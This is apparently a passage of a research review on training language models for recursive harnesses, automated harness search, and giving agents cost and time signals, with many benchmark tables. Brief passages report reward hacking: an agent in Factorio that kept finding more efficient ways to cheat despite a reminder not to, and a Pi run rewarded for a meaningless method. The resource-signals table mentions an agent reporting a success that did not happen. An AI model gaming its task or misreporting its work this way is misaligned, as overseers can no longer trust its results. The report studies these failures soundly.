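Most models that researchers have tested as RLMs were not trained in the recursive harness and relied on the prompt to learn how to use it. Training can teach a model to use the harness in advance, and might also teach it to split up tasks it has never seen.

### A thousand runs from a larger model

In the paper that introduced the RLM, Zhang and colleagues made a first attempt at training a model to act as one. They had Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, try 750 long-document tasks as an RLM, three times each. They then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate the roughly 1,000 runs that remained after filtering and correction. The resulting model is called RLM-Qwen3-8B.

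The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only as a root model. Each example was one turn from a Qwen3-Coder run, with the history so far as the input and Qwen3-Coder's next piece of code as the output to imitate. They expected Qwen3-8B to need less help with sub-calls, because these are ordinary requests to read something and answer. Qwen3-8B had also answered the sub-calls in Qwen3-Coder's runs, so the examples showed how to direct the same helper that the trained model would have.

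| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 26.0 | 32.0 | 23% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2.0 | 14.0 | 600% |
| OOLONG | 24.0 | 32.0 | 33% |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4.3 | 5.2 | 21% |

The paper's abstract reports a 28.3% improvement "on average", but this is the median of the relative gains, halfway between 23% and 33%. The mean is 169%, because the BrowseComp-Plus score started close to zero. The average gain was 6.7 points.

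Training raised the number of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus from 3 to 21 out of 150, a gain too large to be luck. On OOLONG, the trained model solved only four more tasks out of 50. Training also at least halved the average cost on every benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better decisions and fewer mistakes.

### Familiar calls in an unfamiliar task

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much larger study of what models learn from such training. A model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, called in-distribution inputs. An ordinary agent's history grows at every step, so on a long task it soon has to act on an input unlike its training data. A harness can avoid this by giving every model call a familiar, solvable input even when the whole task is new, a property Zhang and colleagues call "locally in-distribution". An input counts as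 familiar if the model can handle it reliably, even if that exact text never appeared in training.

Two of their OOLONG runs show how this works. In training, an RLM had to identify which of two categories was more common among 787 questions. It sent the questions to sub-calls in batches of 20 and counted the labels with code. In a later test with 6,374 questions, it wrote much the same program. The number of sub-calls rose from 41 to 321, but each batch still contained 20 questions, and the root model took seven turns instead of eight.

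Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the test score. If the best possible score is 1, then:

test score ≥ 1 − training error − root shift − execution shift

The root shift is how much the root model's choice of program changes on the new tasks. The execution shift is how much the score of a given program changes. Suppose a model scores 0.90 in training, writes a different program in 5% of the new runs, and its usual program scores 0.10 lower on the new tasks. Its test score will be at least 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75. The formula can't be used to predict how large either shift will be, but it shows that a good program can still fail if the sub-calls give wrong answers.

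### Short practice, long tests

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared the plain model, the coding harness Pi with the input in a file, a CodeAct-style REPL without sub-calls, and the RLM. They trained only the root model for the RLM, but also trained the helper agents for Pi.

The table shows scores out of 100 on the long versions, before and after training on all six short tasks together. LongBench Pro contains varied questions about documents, and in Ada-LEval the model must choose the best answer from many candidates.

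| Task | Length compared with training | Plain model | Pi | REPL without sub-calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 64 times | 0 → 1 | 13 → 33 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks | 2–8 times | 8 → 8 | 17 → 12 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBench Pro | 8 times | 30 → 37 | 29 → 20 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG | 8 times | 32 → 32 | 20 → 20 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4 times | 24 → 28 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
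| Ada-LEval | 16 times | 28 → 36 | 6 → 10 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

Before training, the RLM beat the plain model on only two of the six tests. After training, it had the highest score on all six. The MRCRv2 comparison favors the RLM because the inputs, at 2 to 4 million tokens, far exceed the plain model's window. OOLONG-Pairs is a fairer test because its 32,000-token inputs fit easily. On that test, the plain model gained 4 points and the RLM gained 57. Each test has only 20 to 115 tasks, so small gaps, such as the one on LongBench Pro, are weak evidence.

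Some of the improvement comes from general familiarity with the harness. Training an RLM only on GraphWalks, which involves following links in a network, raised its OOLONG-Pairs score from 18 to 39, more than a third of the gain from training on all six tasks. But its OOLONG score stayed at 32, so improving on OOLONG also required training on tasks more like it.

### When code is enough

GraphWalks hardly needs sub-calls. The trained RLM found every point that links to a given one by searching the text with a line of code, which works on text of any length. The REPL without sub-calls therefore improved about as much as the RLM. On OOLONG, where the model has to judge what each question is about, training without sub-calls lowered the score from 14 to 0.

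A run by Pi shows how RL can reward a method that doesn't work. To compare two categories in an OOLONG list of questions, Pi had a helper use a shell command to count the lines with each label. The questions have no labels, so the counts were meaningless. The helper returned 12 and 1, and Pi's answer happened to be right, which earned full marks. On a list eight times longer, Pi repeated the two requests almost word for word, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

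### Training with less advice

In these experiments, the RLM's prompt included a long passage on directing sub-calls. It advised the model to plan first, delegate long reading, put up to about 100,000 characters in each sub-call and send about 20 sub-calls at a time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training without this passage and found similar trends on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, MRCRv2, the model learned a method that ran into context-window problems on longer inputs.

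This is some of the most direct evidence that training can replace hand-written advice. However, the model still had a shorter prompt that explained the tools, stated how much a sub-call could handle and told it to inspect the input before answering.

Even when given the advice, the model didn't follow it closely. In the OOLONG runs, it apparently took the limit of 20 sub-calls at a time to mean 20 questions per sub-call. In the test it then sent 319 sub-calls at once, each with only about 2,000 characters of the list. The prompt warns against large batches of tiny sub-calls, but RL rewards correct answers, and this method produced them.

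### The same plan on different material

Zhang and colleagues also trained models in one domain and tested them in another. The RLM transferred best in all three pairs of domains they tried. In one training run, it had to rank 300 tweets by how well they fitted the description of implicitly accusing a Gulf monarchy of duplicitous hedging. It used a separate sub-call to score each tweet from 1 to 10, then sorted the tweets by score. In the test, it used the same program to find chatbot conversations in which the AI presented a role-played identity as its real one. Its ranking score was 0.91 out of 1 in training and 0.77 in the test.

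But the researchers gave the model the same extra hint in both ranking domains, so part of the strategy may have come from the prompt.

Skills from the six short tasks transferred less well to the eight harder benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues had used to test untrained RLMs. Training raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score as an RLM from 15.3 to 22.3, which only matched the score of the same model used alone. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 46.1 to 48.5.

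### Practice with fake sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried surrogate harness training, in which a model practises on invented tasks that call for the same plan as the real ones:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 studies examples from a separate part of each benchmark, along with some runs by the untrained model, and works out a program that could solve that kind of task.
2. It builds a set of synthetic tasks that have different content but yield to the same program.
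3. An RLM attempts the synthetic tasks with the program as a hint.
4. GPT-5-mini and an automatic score determine which runs to keep.
5. Qwen3.8-27B learns to imitate 8,015 root-model runs and 1,465 sub-calls.

The resulting model, RLM-27B, had no RL in the harness. Most of the training concerns the root model, so some of the sub-calls can be simulated. For BrowseComp-Plus, the synthetic tasks use an encyclopedia of invented towns, people and works. When the root model sends pages to a sub-call, an ordinary program looks up the answer. The program is designed to make errors 3–13% of the time and skip any document after the eighth, so the root model has to cope with imperfect results. RLM-27B took an average of 96 seconds per run on these tasks, compared with 240 seconds on the real benchmark.

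RLM-27B averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, 12.4 points (26.9%) more than Qwen3.8-27B in the same harness. The gain varied greatly. In the table, a question shares wording with the training tasks if it has at least one 13-word sequence in common with them.

| Benchmark | Questions that share wording | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LooGLE v2 | 96% | 51.4 | 82.0 |
| CTC-Bench | 100% | 19.1 | 39.8 |
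| ExpertLongBench | 100% | 53.1 | 71.2 |
| CorpusQA | 100% | 48.4 | 61.6 |
| OOLONG-Real | 40% | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| LongReason | 0% | 85.3 | 90.1 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 0% | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0% | 64.8 | 64.9 |

The average gain was 18.5 points on the five benchmarks with shared wording and 2.2 on the other three. Only the instructions and question templates were shared, not the material to analyse, so the larger gain doesn't suggest that the model memorised answers. It may have learned to recognise a type of question and recall the program that goes with it. The other three benchmarks may also have been harder to improve, especially LongReason, where the score was already high. Each benchmark had its own set of synthetic tasks, so the average gains don't measure how RLM-27B would handle other kinds of task.

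Claude, not RLM-27B, worked out the plans. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B by RL on the synthetic tasks without giving it the programs as hints. It gained 6.8 points, a little over half of RLM-27B's gain. A model can evidently discover part of the strategy on its own, at least in tasks built to suit it.

RLM-27B worked more efficiently than the untrained model. It made at least one sub-call in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and took 6.5 turns on average instead of 18.4. It reached the turn limit in 1% of runs, down from 33%. Total tokens per run fell by almost half, from about 721,000 to 385,000, but output tokens rose from about 15,000 to 65,000. If output costs five times as much as input, as it does with Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per run falls by only 17%, ignoring discounts for cached text.

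### Four tasks in a row

RLM-27B had to solve sets of four tasks in sequence. It completed fewer sets with a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM than it did by default, but more after it was trained to do so. Its failure to delegate by default was largely a result of the set-up, because it had no tool for handing over tasks and its prompt told it to solve them all "in THIS session". The results therefore don't show that the model never thinks of delegating unless it has been trained to.

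The turn limits also differed between conditions. The model had 80 turns for the whole set by default, 80 per RLM call with the hint, and 20 per RLM call after training. The trained version also received a line stating which tasks it had finished.

Zhang and colleagues report how many tasks the model solved in each of 2,000 sets, which is enough to calculate its success rate at each position. Each percentage counts only the sets in which the model reached that position.

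| Condition | First task | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 96% | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Hint to hand over | 83% | 80% | 83% | 85% |
| Training to hand over | 94% | 90% | 96% | 95% |

In a single session, the model did about 12 points worse on later tasks than on the first, presumably because of its growing history. With the hint, it did no worse on later tasks, but its success rate on the first task, before any handover, fell by 13 points. The model followed the hint, handing over 2.06 times per set, almost exactly as often as the plan required, but the long instructions seem to have interfered with its work on the tasks. Training kept the benefit of fresh contexts and recovered most of the lost performance.

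The same training didn't help Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 9.9% of the sets afterwards, compared with 19.3% in one session. It solved individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, and it may have needed more than 20 turns per call.

The experiment shows that training can turn a written rule into a reliable habit. It provides little evidence about judgement, because handing over was the right choice after every solved task and the researchers scripted the handover turns in the training examples. A test of judgement would include task sets in which handing over is sometimes a mistake, for instance because a later task depends on something the model learned in an earlier one.

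### Fresh contexts in very small models

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied the effect of fresh contexts in more controlled conditions. They trained small six-layer models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, add(square(double(2)), 1) gives 4, then 6, then 7. One model read the complete record of the calculation at each step. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem and returned only the answer. It is simpler than an RLM because it has no REPL.

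Given enough examples, both models did almost perfectly on calculations like those in training. The table shows what happened as the record of the calculation grew beyond the training limit of 595 tokens.

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Model that read everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
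| 2–2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The model that read everything soon did no better than guessing a digit at random. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules. A model that sees the whole record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happens to match the answer in the training examples. They prove that if a shortcut is simpler than any rule that uses only the subproblem, a model that learns the shortcut will get some familiar subproblem wrong when the surrounding text changes. A model that never sees the surrounding text can't make this mistake.

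The recursive model did worse on the longest calculations because some of the subproblems were longer than any in training. Its training data showed the correct way to split every calculation, an advantage that an RLM lacks. The results support using fresh contexts once a task has been split well, but they don't show that a model can learn to split an unfamiliar task.

### A skill tied to its harness

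A model trained in one harness may do worse in others. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) separate knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to act through a particular harness. They trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs by a larger model, using harnesses that differed mainly in how the model had to write its actions. The table shows success rates on a test in which the model calls a series of functions.

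| Training | Built-in tool calls | Calls written in JSON | Calls written in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Built-in tool calls only | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| All three harnesses | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

Training with built-in tool calls alone almost eliminated the model's ability to do the same tasks in JSON, a structured text format. Training in all three harnesses avoided this and gave better results in each. But in a fourth harness left out of training, the trained model did only about as well as the untrained one.

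The model had mostly lost skill with the harness rather than knowledge of the tasks. When Lee and colleagues trained it only on runs from the other two harnesses, its score with built-in tool calls fell to 8.5%. They also trained it on exercises that used built-in tool calls but spelled out every step. With these exercises alone it scored 32.5%, and with the exercises and the runs from the other harnesses combined it scored 58.8%. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model a new harness without collecting full solutions in it.

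RL did much less damage. On a set of medical-record tasks, RL in one harness raised the score in that harness from the untrained model's 36.1% to 59.8% and didn't lower scores in the other three. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat this on the function-calling test, where imitation had done the most harm.

RLM-27B learned by imitation in a single harness, the kind of training that caused the largest losses in Lee and colleagues' tests. It may have lost much less, because it is larger than the models they tested and they tested no recursive harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores for RLM-27B all come from the RLM harness, so they don't measure whether it became worse as an ordinary agent.

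## Having models write and improve the scaffolding

A developer who uses a closed model can't retrain it, and a model trained in one harness may do worse in another. Writing better prompts by hand avoids both problems, but someone has to read the failed runs and guess what would have helped. Since 2025, several systems have given that job to a model, which reads the failures, edits the prompt, the tools or the harness code, and keeps the edits that score better, all without changing the agent's weights.

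### The loop and what people put into it

Most of these systems follow the same outline:

1. People supply a starting harness, a set of tasks, a way of scoring the results and a budget.
2. The agent attempts some of the tasks, and the software saves the runs and their scores.
3. A model called the proposer reads these records, looks for the causes of failure and writes a new version of the harness.
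4. The agent attempts tasks with the new version.
5. If the new version scores better, the software keeps it.
6. The search goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out. Ideally, the best version then faces tasks that played no part in the search.

The proposer decides what to write, but people decide what counts as better, choose which failures the proposer sees, and write the search procedure, sometimes at length. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave its proposer a guide of several pages, with rules against edits that help only one task and against components that show no benefit for two rounds.

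### From one prompt to a playbook

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to prompts. In each round, GEPA runs one version of the prompts on a small batch of tasks and collects the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The proposer then rewrites one prompt, and GEPA keeps the new version only if it scores higher than the old one on the same batch.

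For each task in a separate set, GEPA records which prompt version did best, and it picks versions to edit in proportion to the number of tasks they lead. If version A leads on six tasks and version B on four, GEPA edits B 40% of the time, even if A's average is much higher. This lets GEPA keep building on a prompt that has solved something the others can't.

GEPA expanded a one-line prompt asking for a search query into about a page of advice on finding what the first search had missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. Across six tasks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. The model that proposes new prompts can learn much more from an error message than from a reward of 0 or 1.

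Repeated rewriting can also make a good prompt worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and whose accuracy on AppWorld's simulated apps was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

Their system, ACE, avoids this by dividing the work among three roles. A generator attempts the tasks, a reflector draws lessons from its runs, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a list, so the model never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the generator.

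With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA raised it to 46.4. (JAZ later matched ACE on AppWorld with a different model.) ACE still reached 57.2 without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. A task of labelling financial documents gave no such signal, and an agent's score fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it updated its notes as it went without the answers.

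ACE adds thousands of tokens of guidance, whereas Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. These results may be compatible, because much of ACE's guidance is detail about particular apps that a model couldn't guess, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was running without its reasoning mode. Anthropic mostly deleted general programming advice that its newer models no longer needed.

### Searching over whole harnesses

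*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.6), rewrite the harness's code as well as its prompts. The proposer chooses what to read from a folder that holds the code, scores and full run records of every earlier version. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In the most demanding experiment, the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round.

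The full records made a large difference. On a set of classification tasks, the best harness scored 56.7% when the proposer could read them, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and summaries of the runs. As in compaction, a summary can leave out details the proposer needs.

The evolved harness averaged 48.6% on test questions from the same three datasets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where it scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. It also did better at predicting diseases from symptoms, scoring 86.8% to ACE's 77.8%.

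### Harness-Zero on a chemistry task

Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an evolved harness can still help strong models. In their USPTO task, the agent gets a molecule and must name the ingredients that a database of patented reactions lists for making it. Kimi K3 built the harness in three rounds from the failures of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 500 training tasks. The harness includes tools that propose and check sets of ingredients, notes on chemistry, and guards that reject an answer if its atoms don't add up.

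Ye and colleagues then tested models on 100 other tasks, first in a minimal harness with only a shell and then with the evolved harness added. In a separate setup, the model reviewed each of its steps before the harness carried it out, with or without the evolved guidance. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Evolved harness | Review without guidance | Review with evolved guidance |
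|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16.0 | 48.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0 | 58.0 | 32.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.0 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0 | 66.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gain, taken alone, might be luck, but the other three models gained 25 to 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with the evolved harness than GPT-5.6 Sol did without it. Extra checking by itself barely helped, and it seems to have hurt the weakest model. When that model reviewed its steps with the evolved guidance, it replaced 66% of them, often with worse ones.

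These results show that scaffolding still matters in some cases, but it may no longer matter much for GPT-5.6 Sol on more ordinary work. The same method changed its score from 83% to 84% on spreadsheet tasks and from 96.4% to 94.6% on AppWorld, each a difference of one task or scenario. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still gained 16 points on AppWorld.

Besides advice about how to work, the chemistry harness supplies specialised software and facts about reactions, which even a model with perfect judgement might lack. Some of the gain may come from formatting rather than chemistry, because the scorer compares text and gives no credit for the right molecule in the wrong notation, and one of the tools rewrites answers in the standard form. Lee, Nair and colleagues used the same reaction data in their classification tests, where they searched for better ways for the model to store and retrieve solved examples.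 The resulting harness scored only 14%, compared with 12% for the model with no examples. The models and test formats differ, but the small improvement suggests that the chemistry tools were an important part of Ye and colleagues' gain.

The USPTO inputs are short, so the results don't tell us whether a strong model still needs help with dividing up a long document.

### Editing the harness during the work

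All these searches finish before the agent starts a user's task. *Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the harness to each new task, with no correct answers to learn from. The agent first attempts the task in its usual harness. An editor model reads the run and writes two new versions of the harness, one to fix general faults such as poor planning and one to add knowledge of the subject. The agent tries both, the editor combines the changes that seem to have helped, and the agent runs the task a final time. The system stores lessons in a library for later tasks.

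Having Claude Opus 4.8 edit GLM-5's harness raised GLM-5's average on a benchmark of office and programming work from 64.2 to 75.7. Some of that gain could reflect Claude's abilities rather than GLM-5's. But Claude Opus 5 also gained 3.0 to 5.5 points on three benchmarks when it edited its own harness. In that test, the system ran each task about eight times and chose among the results, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

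Testing the edits was essential because a model's unaided guess about what will help an agent can be quite bad. When the editor changed the harness without seeing any runs or using the library, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on programming tasks fell from 73.4 to 63.2.

Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* lets the agent edit its harness while it works. It combines a recursive language model with Continual Harness, a system that stores four kinds of text and code: notes on how to behave, facts to remember, skills, and descriptions of helper agents. The agent can change any of these directly or call a "refine" command, which reads the record of the agent's work and makes the smallest edit likely to help. The hand-written base prompt stays fixed, and the agent or user can undo a bad edit.

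In Factorio, a game about building factories, refinement turned successful layouts into reusable skills, and production rose from run to run. The agent then discovered a command that put materials directly into its machines. It had a recurring reminder not to cheat, but refinement began producing more efficient ways to cheat.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compared the harness with others on long inputs. Every harness kept these inputs in a file. The table shows scores out of 100.

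| Model and harness | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, Prime Agent | 70.0 | 87.4 |
| GLM-5.2, Pi | 42.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, Prime Agent | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Prime Agent | 94.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 90.0 | 89.5 |

GLM-5.2 did much better in Prime Agent, but the two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well in their own companies' harnesses. Prime Intellect's launch post had reported a score of only 50.0 for Codex on OOLONG. Both stronger models seem able to handle the two tasks at this scale with an ordinary coding harness, as long as the text is in a file. These scores compare whole harnesses, so they don't show how much refinement adds. Prime Intellect notes that no model has yet been trained in Prime Agent, and that models still work awkwardly in it.

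### Moving the guidance into the weights

Once a search has found useful guidance, a developer with access to the weights can train the model to behave the same way without the harness. Ye and colleagues tried the obvious method on the chemistry task, training Qwen3.5-9B to imitate good runs by GPT-5.6 Sol in the evolved harness. Qwen's score fell from 12% to 3%, and it kept calling tools that were no longer available.

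Their alternative keeps the student model in the minimal harness throughout:

1. The student proposes its next step.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol compares the step with a private copy of the evolved guidance. It either accepts the step or replaces it with one that the student could carry out in the minimal harness.
3. The harness runs the accepted step, and the student continues from the result.
4. The student learns to imitate the accepted steps. Afterwards, both the reviewer and the evolved harness go away.

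| Set-up for Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | USPTO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained, evolved harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained separately for each task, minimal harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Trained on all three together, minimal harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

On average, the separately trained models did slightly better without the evolved harness than the untrained model did with it, and they used far fewer tokens. On USPTO, input fell from about 118,000 tokens per task to 15,000 because the model no longer had to read the guidance or make the extra tool calls. But training recovered only 18 of the 26 points that the evolved harness had added on that benchmark. Habits such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it are probably easier to learn from a few hundred examples than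 facts about chemical reactions are.

The evolved guidance made the training work. Reviews without it left the student at 11% on USPTO, and reviews by a model that knew the correct answer raised the student only to 15%. However, on this task GPT-5.6 Sol replaced 88% of the student's steps and wrote 94% of the training text, so the student was mostly imitating a stronger model that followed the guidance. On AppWorld, where the student gained most, the reviewer replaced only 15% of the student's steps.

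Ye and colleagues also identified 28 habits that the untrained model showed only with the evolved harness. On average, the trained models showed these habits in 82% of the cases where the harness had made the difference. One of the lowest rates was 40%, for fetching every page of a long set of results. That is a bad sign for long inputs, where an answer may depend on the last page. The method also can't readily teach context management, because a model with only a shell has no way to edit its own history.

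*Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the harness will stay and trains a small model to use it better. The harness gives the agent facts such as its location and what it is holding, and warns it when it is stuck. At each step, a larger teacher model chooses an action twice, once with this information and once without. The small model learns to prefer the choice made with the information, unless that choice contradicts the harness's records. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

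| Model | With harness | Without harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the teacher | 51.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 9.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harness-aware distillation | 63.4% | 40.3% |

Without the harness, the student lost 23 points, though it still did about as well as its teacher. Hiding only the warnings lowered its score to 56.0%, while hiding only the facts about its situation lowered it to 37.3%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the student had partly learned to notice when it was stuck but still relied on the harness for the facts. VISTA's dashboard also suggests that training may replace advice about what to do, but that a model still needs information about its current state.

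### Overfitting and the price of another search

A search that tries many harnesses will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Liu and Han found that rerunning hard coding tasks changed 13% of outcomes. At that rate, if a search ran 60 equally good harnesses once each on 89 tasks, the top scorer would typically look about 6 percentage points better than it really was.

In their Terminal-Bench experiment, Lee, Nair and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to score it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness solved 76.4% of them, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two hand-written harnesses it started from. Running the winner again would remove the luck from its score, but not any tailoring to those tasks. The researchers checked the harness code for text copied from the tasks, which would catch a memorised answer but not, for example, a time limit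 that happens to suit them.

Their classification results better show how well such a harness generalises. Its lead over ACE fell from 7.7 points on the datasets used in the search to 2.9 on nine new ones. *HERO* (2026) keeps the original harness unless a candidate beats it, which guards against a search that finds nothing useful. But its version of Meta-Harness still needed a separate search of 4 to 11 rounds for each benchmark.

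Such searches can be expensive. Testing 60 harnesses on 89 tasks takes 5,340 runs. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi on a later version of Terminal-Bench, and at that rate the runs would cost about $25,000, not counting the proposer. A company with millions of similar requests might recover that cost quickly, but someone with one unusual document would not.

Developers may not have to repeat the whole search for each new model. Lee, Nair and colleagues used one model to find a method for retrieving solved maths problems, and the method also improved the scores of four other models. Ye and colleagues built a chemistry harness around the failures of a 9-billion-parameter model, and it helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving guidance from a strong model to a weaker one may be harder. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that its guidance lost some of its value in such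 a move, although the loss was 4–7% smaller than with other methods.

Even when an old harness still helps, some of its parts may have become unnecessary or harmful, and finding them takes more test runs. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness while it solves tasks, which removes the need for a separate, stronger proposer. The model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification, but a developer who switches models would have to train the new one too.

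## Deciding what to spend, when to stop and whether the work is right

Most harnesses also set limits and stopping rules before a run begins. For example, a harness may stop a command after 30 seconds, cap a task at 50,000 tokens, and treat the work as finished when the model outputs a completion message. A model could make these decisions itself, but only with information that many harnesses don't provide. Martin lists "hiding or distorting resource signals" among the design mistakes that hold back strong models.

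| Decision | What the model needs to know | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| How long to wait for a command | the time elapsed and how long such a job usually takes | it abandons a program that was running normally, or waits forever for one that has hung |
| How much to spend | the cost so far, the likely cost of continuing and the value of the result | it goes on polishing until the budget runs out |
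| When to save work or shorten the history | how much room and how many steps remain | it rushes to finish, or loses unsaved work |
| Whether to accept the result | evidence from outside its own account of the work | it reports a success that didn't happen |

### Twenty seconds for a 35-second build

*The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 with two harnesses on eight small tasks, for a total of 64 runs. One harness prescribed a workflow and stopped every command after 20 seconds. The other prescribed no workflow, let the model choose a time limit of up to 300 seconds, and reported the cost and elapsed time after every command.

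One task required a build that takes 35 seconds. With a fixed time limit, the agents spent 8 to 10 turns on the task and succeeded in one of four runs. When they could choose the limit, they set a longer one, finished in three turns and succeeded every time, at about a fifth of the cost. Alfred and Bob designed this task to expose the fixed limit, so it doesn't show how often such limits cause trouble. On the other seven tasks, every run succeeded in both harnesses, but the one that let agents choose was 13–17% cheaper.

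A fixed time limit on commands can be very expensive on longer jobs. The Russian news report *Хватит командовать нейросетями. Microsoft почти вдвое сократила расходы на работу ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a long calculation in mini-SWE-agent, which allowed 30 seconds per command. The model checked on the calculation 334 times, and the run cost $70.77. In the Freehand harness, the model allowed up to 24 minutes for a single command and finished the task for $2.28. Every model call reprocesses the history, and a 24-minute wait takes 48 calls at 30 seconds each but only one with a suitable limit.

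Removing the limit altogether creates the opposite problem, as in the PI runs that hung on a command that never returned.

### Freehand: a shell, a memory and a meter

Freehand leaves most of these decisions to the model. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Freehand*, describe a design based on a single rule: the model gets a command line, control over its own history and a running account of what it has used, and makes the other decisions itself. The harness has four main parts:

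- The prompt describes the environment in about 200 words and prescribes no workflow.
- The only tool is a shell, and the model sets the time limit for each command.
- The history is a file that the model can edit, so it chooses what to keep, shorten or delete. Automatic compaction is off by default, according to VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026).
- After every turn, a meter shows the size of the context, the tokens used, the cost and the elapsed time.

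Freehand starts a session with about 350 tokens of fixed text and Codex with about 15,100, according to *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026).

Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with each company's own harness in 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and the benchmarks covered command-line work, scientific computing, research and engineering, desktop use and office automation. Freehand scored higher in all 11, by an average of 5.1 points, and roughly halved the average cost per task, from $6.70 to $3.23. With weaker models, though, the companies' own harnesses did better. The table combines scores from Faisal and from EconoTimes' *Microsoft Freehand Posts a 5.1-Percentage-Point Edge in 11 Evaluations* (2026).

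| Model and benchmark | Company's own harness | Freehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld 2.1 (desktop use) | 68.3%, $14.94 per task | 76.2%, $3.96 per task |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OSWorld 2.1 | 74.9%, $7.49 per task | 80.1%, $2.09 per task |
| GPT-6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4 | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 41.6% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Terminal-Bench 4 | 28.9% | 23.8% |

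Each of the three losses is only three or four tasks out of 63, but together they are reasonable evidence that weaker models still benefit from presets. Alfred and Bob found no such reversal with Haiku 5.5, probably because their tasks were too easy for it to need presets.

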